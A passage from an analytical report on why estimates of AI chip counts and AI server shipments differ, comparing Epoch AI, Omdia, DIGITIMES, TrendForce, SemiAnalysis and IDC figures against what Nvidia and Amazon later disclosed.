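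Shipped chips can also go uninstalled for political reasons. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people familiar with the matter. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile equals about half of the 1.16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI assigned to Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

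The point from which chips are counted also differs by owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts Microsoft's chips from when Nvidia records the sale, which may be to a server manufacturer, so Microsoft's total includes chips in transit. It counts those of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mostly from when a data centre begins operating, which leaves out most chips in transit. Neither total includes unsold stock at Nvidia, whose inventory was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

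### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

Analysts who agree on the number of chips can still disagree about their computing power. Epoch AI now compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Two years earlier, *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024) used 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI considers the choice unimportant for most chips, because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed. If a chip gains more or less than that, its computing power relative to other chips will depend on which measure is used.

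The reliance on peak speed is a more important limitation, because a chip also has to fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips, especially for inference (running finished models). In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times, so a count in H100-equivalents would have left out much of the increase.

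SemiAnalysis adjusts for part of this by multiplying each chip's peak speed by the share of it that training runs typically use. A chip with a peak of 100 units and 40% utilisation then counts the same as one with a peak of 80 and 50% utilisation. The adjusted figure is probably a better guide to what a fleet can train, but utilisation depends on the software and the task, and an outsider can't look it up. Anyone can calculate H100-equivalents from specification sheets, which would be an advantage when two governments disagree about a total.

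### Assigning chips to owners

Custom chips used to be easy to assign to an owner. Epoch AI assigns every Trainium to Amazon and, up to the end of 2025, every TPU to Google. Google no longer owns every new TPU, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of the v7 model from Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's target of one gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026 would take about 600,000 chips, and that Anthropic could own 10% to 20% of that year's TPUs.

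Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because its filings identify its largest customers only as Customer A, Customer B and so on. The letters can refer to different companies from one period to the next, and Nvidia keeps the names secret for competitive reasons (Fortune, 2024). Many of these customers are server manufacturers that resell the chips, so even Nvidia has to estimate where those chips go. Its annual report for the year to January 2026, which Epoch AI quotes, describes its figures for indirect customers as "an estimation based upon multiple factors", including purchase orders and internal sales data.

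Epoch AI starts from what Nvidia's executives tell investors about groups of customers. In most quarters of 2025, "large cloud service providers" accounted for about half of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. It then divides the group's share among the companies, using analysts' estimates and capital spending, and converts each share into chips:

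company's chips = Nvidia chips sold outside China × company's share of data-centre revenue × discount adjustment

The adjustment is needed because large buyers pay less per chip. If buyers with half the market pay 10% less than everyone else, the average price is 95% of the full price, and each dollar they spend buys about 1.06 times as many chips as the average dollar (0.95 ÷ 0.90). SemiAnalysis has reported discounts of 5% to 10%, so the adjustment is only 3% to 6%. The company's share of revenue affects the estimate far more, and for 2024 much of the evidence for that share comes from Omdia.

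### Omdia's estimates for 2024

According to Xataka On's *This Is How Many Chips Microsoft, Meta, and Tesla Purchased From Nvidia*, Omdia based its estimates on companies' capital spending, server shipments, and information from vendors and sales channels. This method relies mainly on data about buyers, supplemented by data from suppliers. Nvidia declined to comment on the results.

Analysts at Bloomberg estimated the same customers' shares of Nvidia's revenue. To compare the two, Epoch AI assumed that the five American companies in Omdia's list made up 45% of Nvidia's total revenue and divided that among them in proportion to their chips:

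| Buyer | Hopper chips bought in 2024 (Omdia) | Omdia's figures as a share of Nvidia's revenue | Share of Nvidia's revenue (Bloomberg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 | – | – |
| Tencent | about 230,000 | – | – |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% |
| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | – |

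Epoch AI chose the 45% to be consistent with Bloomberg's total, so although the two sets of percentages look very close, comparing them tests only the proportions between companies. Those proportions match fairly well. Microsoft bought 2.2 times as much as Meta on Omdia's figures and 2.0 times on Bloomberg's. The match would be less impressive if Bloomberg's analysts also worked from capital spending, which the companies publish.

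Omdia's proportions look more reliable than its absolute numbers, which can be roughly checked against Nvidia's statements. Cloud service providers made up about 45% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2024, and the large ones about 50% in the quarter to January 2025. Omdia's figures for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle add up to 975,000 chips, only 36% of the 2.7 million Hoppers that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold in 2024. Shares of revenue and chips can differ, but this gap is large. Epoch AI notes that Omdia's total for Nvidia was well below its own estimate and may cover only part of the year.

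The list also covers only Nvidia. A press report reposted on an investors' forum as *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors* includes Omdia's figures for AMD chips. By those figures, Meta bought 173,000 AMD chips, and AMD supplied about one-sixth of Microsoft's combined total of 581,000. Microsoft bought more than twice as many Nvidia chips as Meta, but only about 1.5 times as many chips when both brands are counted. Epoch AI treats Omdia's AMD shares as high-end estimates, because it would be unusual for two buyers to take 80% of a product.

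### The gap with Meta's plan

Meta is one of the few buyers whose own figures can be compared with an estimate. According to Epoch AI, Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Hoppers that year and to end the year with computing power equal to 600,000 Hoppers. Omdia's estimate of 224,000 is about a third below the planned purchases.

Omdia could still be right, because Meta announced a plan and never confirmed whether it had carried it out. Some of the chips may have arrived after Omdia stopped counting. Meta may also have bought AMD chips in place of some Hoppers. Omdia's figures for the two brands add up to 397,000, more than Meta had planned to buy from Nvidia alone. The 340,000 target may also have meant all the Hoppers Meta would have by December, including chips from 2023, in which case it would have needed to buy fewer in 2024.

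Omdia's estimate of 224,000 may still have been too low. Bloomberg's estimate that Meta accounted for 9.3% of Nvidia's total revenue equates to about 10.6% of data-centre revenue. Applying that share to Epoch AI's total of 2.7 million Hoppers gives Meta about 285,000, roughly halfway between Omdia's estimate and the plan. But any error in Epoch AI's total would carry over to this figure, and Meta may have bought a different mix of products from other customers. Confirming the number would require Meta's or Nvidia's records.

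### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

When Epoch AI assembled its owner data in April 2026, it had no newer public estimates by company than Omdia's and Bloomberg's, so it extended those. It estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for 13%, Amazon and Google for about 9% each, and Oracle for 7% to 8%.

Epoch AI raised Meta's share, for example, from the roughly 11% implied by the 2024 estimates. At 11%, Nvidia's chips would have taken a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI found this implausible because Meta was rapidly increasing its spending, presumably for AI. The reasoning is sensible, but the result depends on an assumption about Meta's budget as well as on the analysts' original estimates. SemiAnalysis has newer figures by buyer, but they are available only to its clients.

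Reports of orders provide some newer evidence, but they are easy to mistake for shipments. Muhammad Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year*, wrote in 2025 that Nvidia had shipped 3.6 million Blackwells to the four largest American cloud providers, a figure Nvidia had announced at its conference that spring. But Huang later gave a figure of 3 million for all customers outside China up to October, so the 3.6 million must have been mostly orders.

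The Information reported that by January 2025 Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, but the buyers cancelled or delayed some of the orders when the racks overheated. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for a data centre in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI points out that this many chips should cost about $20 billion. The larger sum may also have covered other equipment or a later expansion.

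Including custom chips changes the ranking. Google is near the bottom of Omdia's list, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) ranks it first in the world, with about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the total. Almost 4 million of these come from TPUs, Google's custom chips.

### Buyer, user and country

The data centre in Abilene is part of OpenAI's Stargate building programme. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips there, and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site. Epoch AI estimates that the site had about 250,000 H100-equivalents by September 2025. The chips count as Oracle's in a list of owners and as OpenAI's in a list of users.

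A list of chip owners therefore looks very different from a list of chip users. OpenAI owns almost no chips, yet Epoch AI estimates that it had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used about 1.58 million, less than a third of what Google owned. Google rented out much of the rest or used it for other products. Computing power can also be rented more than once. Microsoft, for example, rents it from smaller cloud companies and then rents it out to its own customers.

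Chips can also change users without being moved, which an estimate based on shipments would not show. For example, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Country totals depend on the same choices. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) shows how much these choices can matter when mapping countries' roles in the wider AI supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland account for nine positions in the chain, while operations on Swiss territory account for one. For Vietnam, the figures are one and four.

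Public estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 15%, partly because researchers count differently. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its newer dataset uses customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips went, and indicates that about 10% of the computing power since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogued 500 large systems by location, found about 15% of their performance in China and 75% in the United States.

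The highest estimate is not necessarily the most accurate. A catalogue of sites measures each country's share accurately only if researchers are equally good at finding sites everywhere. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat Epoch AI's figures for Chinese computing clusters as minimums because they include only verified systems. Public lists also miss American sites. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) traced about 461,000 Hoppers to known systems, or 12% of the 4 million that Nvidia said it had shipped by October 2025. Customs records cover more, but two countries' records of the same trade can differ. Isabel Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

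Rented computing would make a national total ambiguous even if every record were accurate. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Craig Crawford, 2026) summarises reporting by CBS and the New York Times that the Malaysian companies Megaspeed and Aolani received servers with advanced Nvidia chips and provide computing services to China's Alibaba and ByteDance. A count by location assigns those chips to Malaysia, and so does a count by owner, unless ownership is traced to the companies' shareholders. A count by user assigns the rented chips to China. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for some advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, so American export rules now take account of the user as well as the location.

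If a treaty required states to declare their chips, each state could choose whichever counting rule suited it. For example, an American company might own 100,000 chips in Malaysia and rent them to a Chinese company. If the United States declared only chips on its own soil, and Malaysia and China declared only chips owned by their own companies, nobody would declare the 100,000. If the United States instead counted by owner, Malaysia by location and China by user, all three would declare them. Location is probably the best basis for a common rule, because an inspector can visit a building and count the chips inside. The treaty body would then need rental contracts or usage records to learn who was using them.

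## Why the firms' totals differ

Research firms also disagree about the worldwide total. Their public forecasts of AI server shipments in 2026 range from just over 2.5 million to 4.6 million. Much of the gap is probably because the firms define an AI server differently, count different units and publish at different times.

### Five firms on 2026

In July, TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis* (2026) put the year's shipments at nearly 2.8 million AI servers, replacing April's vaguer figure of more than two million. Newtalk's *2026年全球AI伺服器出貨 研調估突破250萬台* (2026) reported in October that DIGITIMES expected more than 2.5 million, including 2.37 million high-end servers, which DIGITIMES defines as those with HBM. The Market Intelligence and Consulting Institute (MIC), a Taiwanese research institute, forecast 4.6 million in September, according to Taipei Times (2026).

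Omdia's forecast comes from a chart published in February. For 2026, Galabov labels two groups of "AI-optimized servers", 2.311 million and 1.276 million, totaling 3.59 million. The chart's key lists four groups, so the full total may be slightly higher. IDC, the fifth firm, publishes revenue rather than a number of AI servers.

The growth rates make it possible to calculate how many servers each firm thinks vendors shipped in 2025:

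| Firm | Forecast made in | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, high-end only | October | 1.52 million | 2.37 million | 56% |
| TrendForce | July | 2.15 million | 2.8 million | 30.5% |
| Omdia | February | 1.86 million | 3.59 million | 93% |
| MIC | September | 3.81 million | 4.6 million | 20.7% |

The year 2025 was over before any of these forecasts came out, yet MIC's figure for it is about 1.7 million above TrendForce's. The gap for 2026 is 1.8 million, so the two firms hardly differ on the change from 2025 to 2026. MIC therefore most likely counts machines that TrendForce leaves out, or counts the same machines in smaller units. The Taipei Times article does not define an AI server, so readers can't tell which.

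Scope may also explain why TrendForce expects much slower growth than DIGITIMES. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) distinguishes high-end AI chips, which rely on HBM, from mid-range ones, which mostly use graphics memory. The firm's July report describes high-end chips as the dominant part of shipments, so the total probably includes servers with mid-range chips. Subtracting DIGITIMES's high-end servers from TrendForce's totals leaves about 630,000 other servers in 2025 and 430,000 in 2026. The two firms could therefore agree about high-end servers if shipments of the others fell by about a third.

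DIGITIMES's own numbers also point to a fall in AI servers without HBM. In June 2025, DIGITIMES forecast 1.81 million AI servers for that year, just over a million of them high-end, which left up to 800,000 without HBM. Its October 2026 figures leave only a little over 130,000. The drop is so steep that DIGITIMES may also have moved some servers between the two categories.

The firms also disagree about shipments of servers of all kinds. *Global server market and shipments, 2026* (Hsiao, 2026), a DIGITIMES report from May, forecast nearly 20 million for the year, while MIC expected 16.6 million and Omdia 15.9 million. DIGITIMES had the lowest count of AI servers but the highest count of servers overall, so its low AI count can't simply be the result of tracking fewer vendors.

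### What counts as one server

"Chip" and "GPU" usually mean a package, which can contain several dies. A card or board carries one or more packages, a server is a computer that contains cards or boards, and a rack is a cabinet that holds several servers.

Servers were easy to count when a typical AI server was a box with eight GPUs. But the 72 GPUs in an Nvidia NVL72 rack can work as one machine, and manufacturers describe racks in different ways. Supermicro's *SuperServer SRS-GB300-NVL72* is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, which the company sells as a single "SuperServer". GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL4* is a 48-GPU rack, which the company describes as 12 servers with four GPUs each.

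One purchase of a 72-GPU rack can therefore appear in the statistics as any of these numbers:

| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Large processor dies | 144 |
| Packages (GPUs) | 72 |
| Boards with two GPUs and one ordinary processor | 36 |
| Trays with four GPUs | 18 |
| Eight-GPU servers with the same number of GPUs | 9 |
| Racks | 1 |

Nvidia itself has sometimes counted dies as GPUs, and similar ambiguities affect estimates of Huawei's output.

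Omdia evidently counts each tray as a server. Galabov estimates 1.276 million servers in 71,000 high-power racks in 2026, or 18 per rack, the same ratio as in 2025 and 2027. If Omdia counted each of these racks as one server, its 2026 total would fall from 3.59 million to 2.38 million. If it converted them to eight-GPU servers, the total would be 2.95 million. The number of chips would be the same in each case.

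DIGITIMES may count trays as well. Its *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) forecasts 25.951 million accelerators for 2027, up 64.5% from 2026, which implies about 15.8 million that year. About 8.5 million of those would be GPUs. According to Newtalk's report, GPU models make up nearly 60% of the high-end servers, or about 1.4 million machines, so each would hold about six GPUs on average. A mix of four-GPU trays and eight-GPU servers would produce that average.

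If both firms count trays, the unit does not explain why Omdia's total is a million servers higher. The firms might still agree on the number of chips, which DIGITIMES puts at 15.8 million. Omdia's 71,000 racks would hold about 5.1 million of them, leaving 10.7 million for its other 2.3 million servers, or between four and five each. This is possible because some servers have only four accelerators. The same 15.8 million chips would fill 2 million eight-chip servers or 3.9 million four-chip servers, a range almost as wide as the one between the firms' forecasts.

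The growth rates are harder to reconcile. Even if each high-power rack counted as one server, Omdia's total would rise by about 73% in 2026, compared with DIGITIMES's 56% for high-end servers. Different publication dates may explain part of the gap. Galabov warned in February that a memory shortage could disrupt server production, and DIGITIMES reported in August that shortages of memory, processors and circuit-board materials had held back shipments. The rest could be a real disagreement about how many machines vendors would deliver.

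The move to racks could explain why Stolarski and colleagues reported a 10.8% fall in GPU servers for the second quarter of 2026, while DIGITIMES forecast strong growth for the whole year and a larger share for GPU models. A buyer who orders ten 72-GPU racks instead of 90 eight-GPU servers gets the same 720 GPUs. The server count falls from 90 to 10 if the analyst counts each rack as a server, or rises to 180 if the analyst counts each tray.

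IDC defines a server as "a multiuser computing device that accesses and delivers services via a network", which could describe a tray or a rack. The average price of $170,200 doesn't show which one IDC counts, because it covers everything from small servers with a single graphics card to 72-GPU racks, which would cost around $3 million at Epoch AI's estimated prices.

A treaty that asked states to declare servers would have the same problem, because a state could count one rack as either 1 server or 18. If states instead declared chip packages by model, their figures would be much easier to compare with other evidence.

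### Market shares

Market shares may look easier to compare than totals, but they also depend on the unit. These estimates of the custom-chip share all concern 2026:

| Share of | Source | Custom chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | TrendForce, January | 28% |
| High-end AI servers | Newtalk, citing DIGITIMES, October | just over 40% |
| High-end accelerators | DIGITIMES, October | 46% |
| Revenue from servers with accelerators, second quarter | Stolarski and colleagues | 24% |

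TrendForce and DIGITIMES report different custom-chip shares partly because TrendForce counts a broader range of servers. DIGITIMES's share, just over 40% of high-end servers, is about 950,000 machines, which would be 34% of TrendForce's total of 2.8 million. This difference in scope accounts for about half of the gap. Publication dates don't explain the rest, because TrendForce lowered its share slightly in April, citing delays to Meta's own chip, which moved it further from DIGITIMES's figure.

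Custom chips have a smaller share of revenue largely because they are cheaper. Epoch AI's median price for Google's TPU v7 is about $12,000, while its estimates for Nvidia's GB300 work out to $38,000 to $50,000. IDC's category also includes servers with reprogrammable chips called FPGAs and excludes accelerators that buyers install themselves. The growth in custom chips' revenue share is clearer than its exact size, since IDC's figures imply it was only about 11% a year earlier.

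None of these percentages measures computing power. If the average GPU in DIGITIMES's 2026 count were twice as fast as the average custom chip, custom chips would supply about 30% of the computing power despite making up 46% of the chips. The actual share of computing power depends on the mix of models, which the headline shares leave out.

The choice of unit can change which company comes first. DIGITIMES's *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (2026) forecasts that Google's TPU models will make up more than 40% of 4.65 million AI servers in 2027, overtaking Nvidia. But DIGITIMES's October chip forecast gave Nvidia 35.1% of high-end accelerators in 2027 and Google 30.9%. Both forecasts can be true if TPU servers hold fewer chips than Nvidia servers. Google's 8 million chips in roughly 1.9 million servers would average just over four per server.

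Firms also disagree about when custom chips will outsell GPUs. In October 2025, TrendForce expected this to happen in 2026, although it may have been referring to growth rather than volume. DIGITIMES expects it in 2027 and forecasts 15.3 million custom chips that year. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* forecasts that custom chips will pass 15 million and outnumber GPUs in 2028. DIGITIMES and Counterpoint both count chips rather than trays or racks, so a difference in units cannot explain the one-year gap between their forecasts. Unless they define custom chips differently, they disagree about how quickly production will grow.

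### Revisions to forecasts

TrendForce raised its forecast for 2026 growth in AI server shipments several times, from more than 20% in October 2025 to more than 28% in January 2026 and nearly 31% in August. Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026) reported the August increase, which TrendForce attributed to stronger demand for Nvidia's rack systems, new custom chips at Google and Amazon, and faster deployment of domestic chips in China.

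On a base of 2.15 million servers, the change from 20% to 31% adds about 240,000 machines. But a growth forecast can also rise because the analyst lowered the previous year's estimate. For example, a forecast of 2.58 million servers is 20% growth from 2.15 million but 28% growth from 2.02 million. In October 2025, TrendForce lowered its growth forecast for 2025 to about 24%, so the base was changing too. Its press releases gave percentages without server counts, so readers could not tell how much of each revision came from the base.

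DIGITIMES reversed its forecast for GPUs' share in 2026. DIGITIMES's *Google TPU stays strong, Inventec confident for 2026 server outlook* cited a forecast that shipments of custom-chip servers would grow by 64.2% and those of GPU servers by 43.8%, so GPUs would lose share. By October, DIGITIMES expected GPUs to gain share. According to Newtalk, Nvidia's GB300 racks had shipped more smoothly than the previous generation, while TPU servers were in short supply.

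SemiAnalysis made a much larger revision to its long-range forecast. 456X Semi-AI (2026), in *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, reports that the firm updated its model on 13 November 2026, 11 days after the previous release. With the figures for 2028 and 2030 from EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026), the changes were:

| Year | New forecast of spending on accelerators | Change |
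|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $392 billion | almost none |
| 2027 | $627 billion | −19% |
| 2028 | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | $923 billion | −40% |

SemiAnalysis blamed the change in its forecast mainly on slower revenue growth at the leading AI developers and tighter financing for data centres. It also expected the American midterm elections, held the day after the earlier release, to delay 5.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, but gave this less weight. The forecast for 2026 hardly changed, presumably because buyers had already ordered most of that year's chips.

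A firm can lower its spending forecast by more than its chip forecast if it expects lower prices. For 2030, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending by 40% but of processor silicon area by only 15% and of HBM by 12%, because it expected lower prices. It also cut its forecast of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue for 2026 to 2030 by 11% without changing the number of chips. For 2028, however, it lowered HBM demand by 30%, slightly more than spending, so lower prices alone don't explain that year's cut.

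### Revisions to the past

Forecasts for 2030 don't matter for counting existing chips, but estimates of past shipments also change. In August, DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026) forecast that shipments of all servers would rise by 2.8% in the third quarter and pass 5 million for the first time. In November, DIGITIMES's *產銷調查：美系雲端Arm架構新機發力 4Q26全球伺服器將季增5.5%* (2026) estimated that they had fallen by 0.8% instead.

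DIGITIMES's *4Q26伺服器出貨續強 Vera Rubin供應受限、Arm架構CPU成主角* (2026) forecasts 4.89 million servers for the fourth quarter, up 5.5% from the third, so the third quarter came to about 4.64 million, at least 7% below the August forecast. About half of that difference came from weaker growth, and the rest came from a lower estimate for the second quarter, which had already ended. The August figures put the second quarter at 4.86 million or more, while the November figures imply about 4.67 million, a reduction of about 4%.

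IDC's revisions look smaller. Seminara and Fernandez (2026), in *Worldwide Server Market finished 2025 with an all-time record*, put 2025 server revenue at $444 billion, while the table in IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) puts it at $453.5 billion, about 2% more. The same page has two forecasts for 2026, $685.1 billion in the text and $701.6 billion in the table. The text gives its forecast as 54% above 2025, which is correct only if the 2025 total is the older figure of about $444 billion, so IDC may have updated the table but not the text.

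DIGITIMES's figure for high-end servers in 2025 changed much more. In June 2025, the firm forecast just over a million, but the growth rate it published in October 2026 implies 1.52 million. Vendors may have shipped far more than DIGITIMES expected, or DIGITIMES may have started counting trays instead of racks, which would have added about 480,000 servers in 2025 on Omdia's figures. A subscriber with both reports could check whether the definition changed, but someone who saw only the headlines might treat the whole 50% difference as forecast error, even if part of it came from a change of unit.

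### SemiAnalysis's case for its data-centre tracking

SemiAnalysis argues that its near-term data-centre forecasts are stable because it checks individual sites. Its June article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) responded to press reports that half of the American capacity due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Those reports relied on an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that only about 5 of the 12 gigawatts due that year were under construction. SemiAnalysis replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves.

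Over the previous six months, SemiAnalysis had changed its forecast for hyperscalers' own North American data centres at the end of 2026 by only about 1%, and its forecast for colocation sites, which developers build and rent to other companies, by less than 5%. Its analysts review each site dozens of times a year and visit some in person. They also place speculative projects in 2028 or later, so cancelling one does not affect the 2026 total.

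One example is a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius. The developer promised 100 megawatts by the end of 2025, but in mid-December SemiAnalysis estimated from satellite images that only about 25 megawatts had power. This is good evidence that SemiAnalysis can catch a false claim about a building.

The small revisions are weak evidence that the overall forecast is right. A new data centre can take more than four years from the purchase of land to delivery, so a forecast for the end of the current year should not move much. Delays at some sites can also offset faster progress at others, and a forecast that was wrong from the start can go unrevised.

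SemiAnalysis also chose which successes to mention. It cites its forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 gigawatts of power in use at the end of 2026, which exactly matched CoreWeave's guidance. But that guidance was also a forecast, and in June neither company could know how much power CoreWeave would be using in December.

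## Estimates compared with figures the chipmakers later disclosed

Three chipmakers have published unit counts that can be compared with estimates: Nvidia in late October 2025, Amazon in February 2026 and Cambricon in March 2026. Huawei publishes no unit counts. A comparison tests an estimate only if the analyst made it before the chipmaker disclosed the figure, because an analyst who knows the figure can adjust assumed prices or market shares to match it. Five of the eight comparisons here meet that condition, but only one of those five involves any of the four main research firms, and it concerns a price rather than a number of chips.

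### Nvidia's Hoppers and Blackwells

Nvidia counts the two large dies in each Blackwell package as separate GPUs, so its Blackwell figure has to be halved to give the number of packages. Jensen Huang's slide showed 6 million Blackwell GPUs, or 3 million packages, with the small-print note "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". (Rubin is the generation after Blackwell.) The 4 million Hoppers need no conversion because a Hopper has only one large die.

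The 6 million figure counts Blackwell dies, two to a package, so a reader who missed the small print might add it to the 4 million and report 10 million GPUs, when Nvidia had shipped 7 million outside China. Multiplying the 6 million by the speed of a whole package would also double the estimate of Blackwell's computing power. The 3.6 million Blackwells that Zuhair reported for four cloud companies may also have been dies, which would make them 1.8 million packages.

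Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells over the same period. The Hopper estimate is about 8% too high and the Blackwell estimate 15% too low. These errors nearly cancel in the total of 6.84 million chips, which is only 2% below Nvidia's. The gap is larger in computing power. If each Blackwell counts as 2.5 H100s, Epoch AI's estimates come to about 10.7 million H100-equivalents, 7% below Nvidia's 11.5 million.

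Rounding could explain the Hopper error but not the Blackwell one. If Nvidia rounded to the nearest million, it had shipped between 3.5 and 4.5 million Hoppers, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate. By the same rounding, six million dies could mean 5.5 to 6.5 million, or 2.75 to 3.25 million Blackwells, which is still above Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI adds that the head of a listed company would more likely round sales down than up, which would make the shortfall larger.

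Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much of Nvidia's revenue to Hopper or assumed too high a price for Blackwell. It prices every Blackwell as part of a system that also contains Nvidia's own processors, although Nvidia sells some cheaper versions. Misassigned revenue would explain less than half of the Blackwell shortfall. If Epoch AI counted 300,000 too many Hoppers at about $28,000 each, it assigned them $8.4 billion too much revenue. That would buy 210,000 Blackwells at about $40,000 each, but Epoch AI's Blackwell count is 460,000 too low, so the assumed price was probably too high as well.

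The close match on Hopper is weak evidence that the model is accurate, because Epoch AI had raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's disclosure. It published the dataset in January 2026, about two months after that disclosure. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price. Huang also said that the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates Hopper revenue at about $126 billion from Nvidia's accounts. Dividing that by $25,000 gives 5 million chips, a quarter more than Huang disclosed, while dividing it by $30,000 gives 4.2 million.

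Epoch AI could not fully explain the $26 billion difference. Some of it may be rounding, and some may be revenue from complete servers, software or a lower-grade chip called the L40. The Blackwell error is more informative than the Hopper one, because Epoch AI knew Nvidia's figure and still could not make its model match it.

Huang's figures also allow a rough check on SemiAnalysis. In 2024 the firm listed an average selling price of $24,000 for both the H100 and the H200, 4% below the $25,000 that Nvidia's figures imply. SemiAnalysis published its price first, so the comparison is a real test, but an easy one to pass. If Nvidia rounded its revenue to the nearest $10 billion and its chips to the nearest million, the true average could be from $21,000 to $30,000. Nvidia's average also covers about three years of sales, while SemiAnalysis's price was for one year. SemiAnalysis's count of Hoppers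 is in its paid workbook.

### Amazon's Trainium2

Unlike its Nvidia figures, Epoch AI's estimate for Trainium2 came before the chipmaker, Amazon, disclosed its own count. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total at 2.5 million chips. On 5 February, in its quarterly results, Amazon described Trainium2 as "fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed", which made Epoch AI's estimate 79% too high. About 1.5 Trainium2s equal one H100, so the extra 1.1 million chips were equivalent to roughly 730,000 H100s, or about 5% of the world total that Epoch AI had just published.

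Epoch AI had worked from two data centres where Amazon runs Trainium2s for Anthropic, both part of a programme called Project Rainier:

all Trainium2s = chips at the two sites ÷ the sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2s ÷ Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s

Epoch AI uses satellite data and Amazon's statements to estimate that the sites had about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025, with 714,000 in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 in Madison, Mississippi. It estimates that the sites held 70% to 85% of Anthropic's chips, relying on a SemiAnalysis estimate of Anthropic's capacity before they opened. It also estimates that Anthropic accounts for 60% to 90% of all Trainium2s, but calls this a rough guess.

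The lowest shares give a total of 2.5 million chips and the highest give 1.35 million, so the total varies by more than a million depending on two percentages that Epoch AI could not observe. Epoch AI's current published version of this model has a central estimate of 1.9 million and a 90% range of 1.3 million to 2.7 million. Amazon's number is near the bottom of that range.

The count of chips at the sites may also have been too high. Amazon had confirmed nearly 500,000 at New Carlisle by October 2025 and planned a million by the end of the year. After the February results, the trade publication Converge Digest still listed "500,000+" for Project Rainier. That figure may have been old, or the expansion may have been running late.

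"Landed" could mean that the chips had reached Amazon or that they were running. Converge Digest's word "deployed" and Amazon's remark that customers had taken all the capacity both favour the second reading. If Amazon counted only running chips, it had received more than 1.4 million. However, the number seems to describe early February, and there would have been fewer chips at the end of December. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told investors "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*.

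Epoch AI allows for an uncertainty of about 10% either way, which would mean its first estimate was between 62% and 98% too high.

The bank Morgan Stanley made a much closer estimate a year earlier. In February 2025, it used TSMC's allocation of packaging wafers to forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Amazon's figure of 1.4 million also includes chips from 2024. A SemiAnalysis chart shows roughly four times as much Trainium2 production in 2025 as in 2024, which would put about 1.12 million of Amazon's total in 2025. If 2024 accounted for between 10% and 30% of the total, Morgan Stanley's forecast was at most 13% too high or too low.

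The match may be partly luck, since Morgan Stanley was forecasting production and Amazon was counting chips that had landed. Morgan Stanley also expected about 180,000 of the newer Trainium3 in 2025. Amazon later said that Trainium3 had "just started shipping at the start of 2026", without giving a number. TSMC may have made 180,000 by December that Amazon shipped afterwards, so the Trainium3 forecast is still untested.

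### Amazon's older chips

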